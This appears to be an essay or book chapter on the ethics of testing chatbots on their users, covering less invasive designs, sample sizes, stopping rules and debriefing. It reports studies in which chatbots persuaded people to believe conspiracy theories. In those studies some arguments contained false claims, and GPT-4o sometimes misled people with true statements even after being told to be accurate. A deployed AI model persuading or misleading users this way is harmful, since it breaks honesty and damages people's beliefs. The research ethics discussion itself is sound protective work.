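By the time Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police, it could only limit the damage, but a tester has more options before a test begins. In 1959 William Russell and Rex Burch proposed three principles for experiments on animals: replace, refine and reduce. The sociologist Matthew Salganik adapts them to online experiments in *Replace, Refine, and Reduce*, a section of his textbook. He says researchers should use a less invasive method if one will answer the question, make the treatment as harmless as they can, and involve no more people than they need.

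Salganik uses Facebook's emotional contagion study as his example. Nobody knew beforehand whether hiding posts would hurt anyone, and the users had not volunteered. The same is true of most tests on a chatbot's unsuspecting users.

### Replacing the experiment

Salganik explains that researchers can't detect emotional contagion just by checking whether people post happier things on days when their feeds are happier, because something else may cause both. On Thanksgiving, for example, Americans see and write cheerful posts because of the holiday. To study contagion without an experiment, researchers need something that changes what a user's friends post without directly affecting the user's own mood.

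In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) matched daily rainfall in the 100 largest US cities to Facebook posts from 1,180 days between January 2009 and March 2012. A rainy day reduced the number of positive posts in a city by 1.19% and increased the number of negative ones by 1.16%. The researchers then looked at friends in other cities where it was dry that day, so the rain could not have affected those friends directly.

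Each extra positive post led a person's friends to write 1.75 more positive posts in total (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.99). Each extra negative post led to 1.29 more negative ones (1.19 to 1.38). By these estimates, a rainy day in New York City produced about 1,500 extra negative posts there and another 700 by friends elsewhere. Future rain had no detectable effect on friends' current posts, as expected if the method works. The results also held after the researchers adjusted for posts about the weather.

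Each of these effects is a total across all of a person's friends, which helps explain why they look much bigger than the contagion study's one word in a thousand. Users had 149 friends on average in 2010, so 1.75 posts is about one extra post for every 85 friends.

Facebook did not alter anyone's feed for this study, and the review board at the University of California, San Diego, waived the requirement for consent. Kramer co-wrote it, so at least one person behind the contagion experiment knew of the method, though perhaps not before January 2012.

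The rain study has its own weaknesses. Someone in Seattle who is miserable about the weather may phone a friend in New York, so the mood may not spread only through the feed. The researchers also counted emotional words, which are a poor guide to feelings. And a study of rain can't show what would happen if Facebook filtered the feed differently. The study could have replaced the contagion experiment as evidence that emotional language spreads between friends, but not as a product test.

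A chatbot company could look for similar accidents in its own history. If technical problems delayed a memory feature by two months in some countries, the company could compare loneliness among users there and elsewhere, provided it was already asking users about it.

### Refining the treatment

Salganik suggests that Facebook could have moved emotional posts up the feed instead of hiding them. Hiding posts at random can hide important news, such as a friend's illness, whereas moving some posts up mostly displaces posts that matter less. This would have been an improvement, but it could still have caused harm. Extra sad posts might have upset Facebook's users, as extra hostile posts made volunteers angrier while they read in the experiment on X. Extra happy posts might also have been harmful, since Facebook was worried that they made people feel left out.

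Facebook could also have hidden fewer posts from each person, but a weaker treatment requires a larger sample. If the effect is proportional to the share of posts hidden, halving that share halves the effect, and detecting it takes four times as many people, so the experiment hides twice as many posts in total. That may still be better if the feared harm occurs only when a large share of a person's posts is hidden, as it might when someone loses nearly all the good news in her feed for a week.

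*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,996 US adults each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. To study whether people would pass the theories on, the last experiment had participants write a mock post and say how likely they would be to share it. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not get anyone to post a conspiracy theory online.

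Asking participants what they would share protected people outside the study, though it measured intentions instead of behaviour. The result was fairly reassuring, because arguing against a theory changed these intentions much more than arguing for it did, even with models that shifted beliefs about equally in both directions.

A researcher can also forbid the chatbot to lie. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%. Belief in the theories rose by an average of 4.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. Such a rule would spoil a test of what a propagandist can do, but not a developer's test of how persuasive an honest product is.

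### Reducing the number of people

The number of people a test needs depends on the smallest effect it has to detect. The table applies the sample-size formula from the voting experiments to the effects in the contagion study, using 80% power and, as Facebook had, two treated groups and two control groups.

| Result to detect | Effect (SD) | People per group | People in all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
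| Hiding posts reduces words of the same emotion | 0.02 | 39,000 | 157,000 |
| Hiding positive posts increases negative words | 0.01 | 157,000 | 628,000 |
| Hiding negative posts increases positive words | 0.008 | 245,000 | 981,000 |

The analysis included about 620,000 people, roughly four times as many as the main question required. That is close to the number the second row requires and well short of the third. Kramer and his co-authors used the results in those two rows as evidence against simple copying. In hindsight, some 460,000 people were in the experiment only to support that argument, which Panger showed to be flawed.

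The researchers could not have known the size of the effects in advance, but they could have decided which question was worth answering and how small an effect would still change what Facebook did. Or they could have started with 40,000 people per group and added more only if the first result left an important question unanswered.

Better analysis can further reduce the number of people a test needs. Salganik cites experiments on the search engine Bing in which researchers used information about each user from before the test to cut the variance of their estimates by about half, which halves the number needed. He suggests that the same method might have spared 350,000 Facebook users.

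That is probably optimistic. Adjusting for an earlier score multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between a person's scores before and during the test. Halving the sample requires a correlation of about 0.7. A word score based on a few short posts varies a lot from week to week, so its correlation was probably much lower. The adjustment would still have taken almost no extra work, because the researchers already had everyone's posts from the week before and had used them to check that the groups were alike.

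### What a small average can hide

An average effect of 0.02 SD could mean that everyone became very slightly sadder, or that 1 person in 100 became much sadder, by 2 SD, while the other 99 did not change. The contagion paper reports only averages, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth.

If none of the *n* people in a study comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3/*n*, as with an agent's harmless drafts. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned surgeons against taking comfort from an absence of harm and recommended this rule, which the statistician James Hanley had described in 1983.

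This "rule of three" follows from a simple calculation. If each person has a probability *p* of being harmed, the chance that none of *n* people is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing no harm is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

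OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. For tests of different sizes, the table shows how many of those users could be harmed even if nobody was harmed in the test.

| People treated, none harmed | Highest plausible rate | Among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 12 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.2 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 120,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 12,000 |

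These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. They apply only if the people in the test resemble the eventual users and the researchers would have noticed the harm. They don't work for harms that also occur without the chatbot, such as mental health crises. For those, researchers have to compare a treated group with a control group, which takes even more people.

The rule of three conflicts with the advice to reduce the number of participants, because a small test exposes fewer people to risk but reveals little about rare harms. The best compromise is to test in stages. A developer might treat 300 people, then 3,000, then 30,000, checking for harm before starting each new stage. This keeps the number of people at risk in each later stage in proportion to the harms that earlier stages have ruled out.

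### Who is at risk, and when to stop

Before the test, a developer should write down what could go wrong and for whom. If the test makes a chatbot more affectionate, one user might stop seeing her friends. Another might turn to the chatbot instead of a doctor in a crisis. A third might be upset when the test ends and the chatbot becomes less affectionate again.

Guesses about who is most vulnerable can be wrong. Costello and colleagues used machine learning to identify whose beliefs the chatbots could shift most. For each person, they added the expected shift if the chatbot argued for the theory to the expected shift if it argued against it. The total was about 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Age, politics and religiosity made no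 reliable difference. Excluding older people would therefore not have protected the most persuadable participants, but one question about trust in AI would have helped identify them. However, the analysis was exploratory, and people who are easy to persuade are not necessarily easy to harm.

Excluding people at risk protects them only during the test, because the product will reach them later. A developer who screens out minors or people with a recent mental health crisis still needs to know how the product affects them. For adults who have had a recent crisis, that calls for a smaller study with full consent and a clinician available.

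Researchers can also protect participants through the chatbot's instructions. In their pilot on social media and mental health, Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to "drop the advocacy above entirely" if a participant expressed distress, and never to discourage anyone from seeking professional care.

Automatic alerts like theirs let a team help individual users, but the developer also needs a threshold for stopping the whole test. Suppose 3,000 people use the affectionate chatbot for a month, and the developer's records show that 2 users in 1,000 normally have a crisis in that time. At that rate, the developer should expect about six crises. The table compares two possible thresholds, assuming that one person's crisis doesn't make another's more likely.

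| Stop when the number of crises reaches | Chance of stopping a harmless test | Chance of stopping if the new tone doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | 54% |
| 9 | 15% | 85% |

A researcher used to the 5% standard for false alarms might choose 12, but would then miss a doubling almost half the time. Stopping needlessly delays the company by a few weeks, so 9 is the better choice.

The team can check this count every day without raising the chance of a false alarm, because a running total can't fall. But a team that compares the groups' averages at five evenly spaced points, using the 5% standard each time, has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. That may be acceptable in a safety check, but it is too high for deciding that a product works.

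People who want the test to succeed shouldn't count the crises, because they are likely to find reasons to leave some out. Drug trials often give this job to an outside committee that sees the results for each group while the researchers don't. A chatbot company could appoint two or three outsiders on the same terms and let them stop the test without asking permission.

### Does debriefing undo the effect?

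Researchers who mislead people usually promise to correct the deception afterwards, and often assume that the correction works. Costello and colleagues tested whether theirs did. Participants whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory first read that the chatbot might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a new copy of the model, which was given the earlier conversation and the persuader's instructions so that it could rebut the false claims one by one.

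In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, the persuasive conversation raised belief by 13.6 points, and the debriefing then lowered it by 19.2, to almost 6 points below its starting level. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief ended about 3 points below its starting level. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the debriefing.

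This is encouraging, but the researchers asked only once, straight after the debriefing, so we don't know what people believed a month later. People who had just learned that they had been fooled may also have wanted to look sensible. Everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy theory got both parts of the debriefing, so the experiment can't show whether the written notice alone would have been enough. The persuasive conversations had also increased people's trust in AI and their belief in other conspiracy theories, but the researchers didn't measure either again after the debriefing.

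If people end up holding a belief less strongly after debriefing than they did before the test, that is welcome when the belief is false, as it was in about nine cases out of ten. It would be a problem in a test about basic income, where the aim is to return people to their original opinion. Debriefing is also harder when a chatbot misleads people with true statements, because there may be no false claim to rebut. GPT-4o sometimes did this after the researchers told it to be accurate.

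Researchers cannot rely on the effect fading on its own. In the pilot by Velez and colleagues, the overall effect on opinions about social media fell from 0.17 SD to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine. But after eight weeks, participants whose chatbot had praised social media were still about 0.1 SD less likely to agree that scientists consider it harmful.

A debriefing also has to reach people. In the eight-week experiment, 268 of the 1,422 people in the covert group did not answer the final survey, so a debriefing at the end of it would have missed almost a fifth of the group. A developer should send the debriefing separately from the survey, by email and inside the app, and record who opens it.

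Testing the debriefing before the field test is better than discovering afterwards that it doesn't work. A developer could recruit people who agree to possible deception, give half of them the persuasive chatbot and half a neutral one, debrief everyone, and ask the same questions that day and a month later. If the debriefing works, the two groups' answers should be alike again. With about 770 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them would extend about 0.1 SD either side of the estimate, narrow enough to rule out a large leftover effect. If the groups still differ, the developer should improve the debriefing or give up the covert test.

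Debriefing cannot undo some harms. If someone withdraws from her friends during a month-long test, an explanation afterward will not restore those friendships, so a test with that risk has to rely on exclusions and early stopping.

### The harm of not testing

All these precautions slow testing, and a company that finds them too burdensome may release the product untested. If a new tone seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, a test on 30,000 people would harm about three of them and might reveal the problem, while an untested release to a billion people would harm about 100,000.

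Yarkoni defended the contagion study partly by arguing that Facebook was always altering its users' experience anyway. He had assumed most people knew this, but after two days of reading reactions he admitted a surprising number didn't. Jeff Kaufman, in the blog post *Ethics of Experimentation*, thought Facebook's reason for the study was good enough and argued that many experiments are completely ethical without informed consent.

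The comparison with an untested release is a strong argument for testing when the company would otherwise release the change. A company that intends to ship a warmer chatbot puts fewer people at risk by testing it first, as long as it is prepared to drop the change if the test goes badly. But if nobody would have released the treatment, the test only adds risk. Facebook had no plan to hide cheerful posts from everyone, so this argument can't justify the contagion study. This requirement is close to Meyer's condition that both versions in an A/B test be acceptable for everyone, but it is stricter, because the company must intend to release the version it tests.

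Researchers who imitate manipulators need a different argument, since they don't intend to release anything. They can say that propagandists will use these methods anyway and that the public should know how well they work. That is a good reason to do the research, but participants take the risk for the public's benefit, so researchers should ask for participants' consent. Asking for consent doesn't have to ruin the result. Costello and colleagues told participants beforehand that information in the study might not be accurate, and their chatbots still raised belief in conspiracy theories by more than ten points.

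A company with a good reason to run a test can still run it badly. In *Think of research ethics as continuous, not discrete*, another section of his textbook, Salganik objects to sorting studies into ethical and unethical ones, because researchers whose work is labeled ethical then feel no need to improve it. A company about to release a warmer chatbot to everyone is justified in trying it on 30,000 people first, but not in using 300,000 when 30,000 would be enough, or in including fifteen-year-olds because it didn't check ages.
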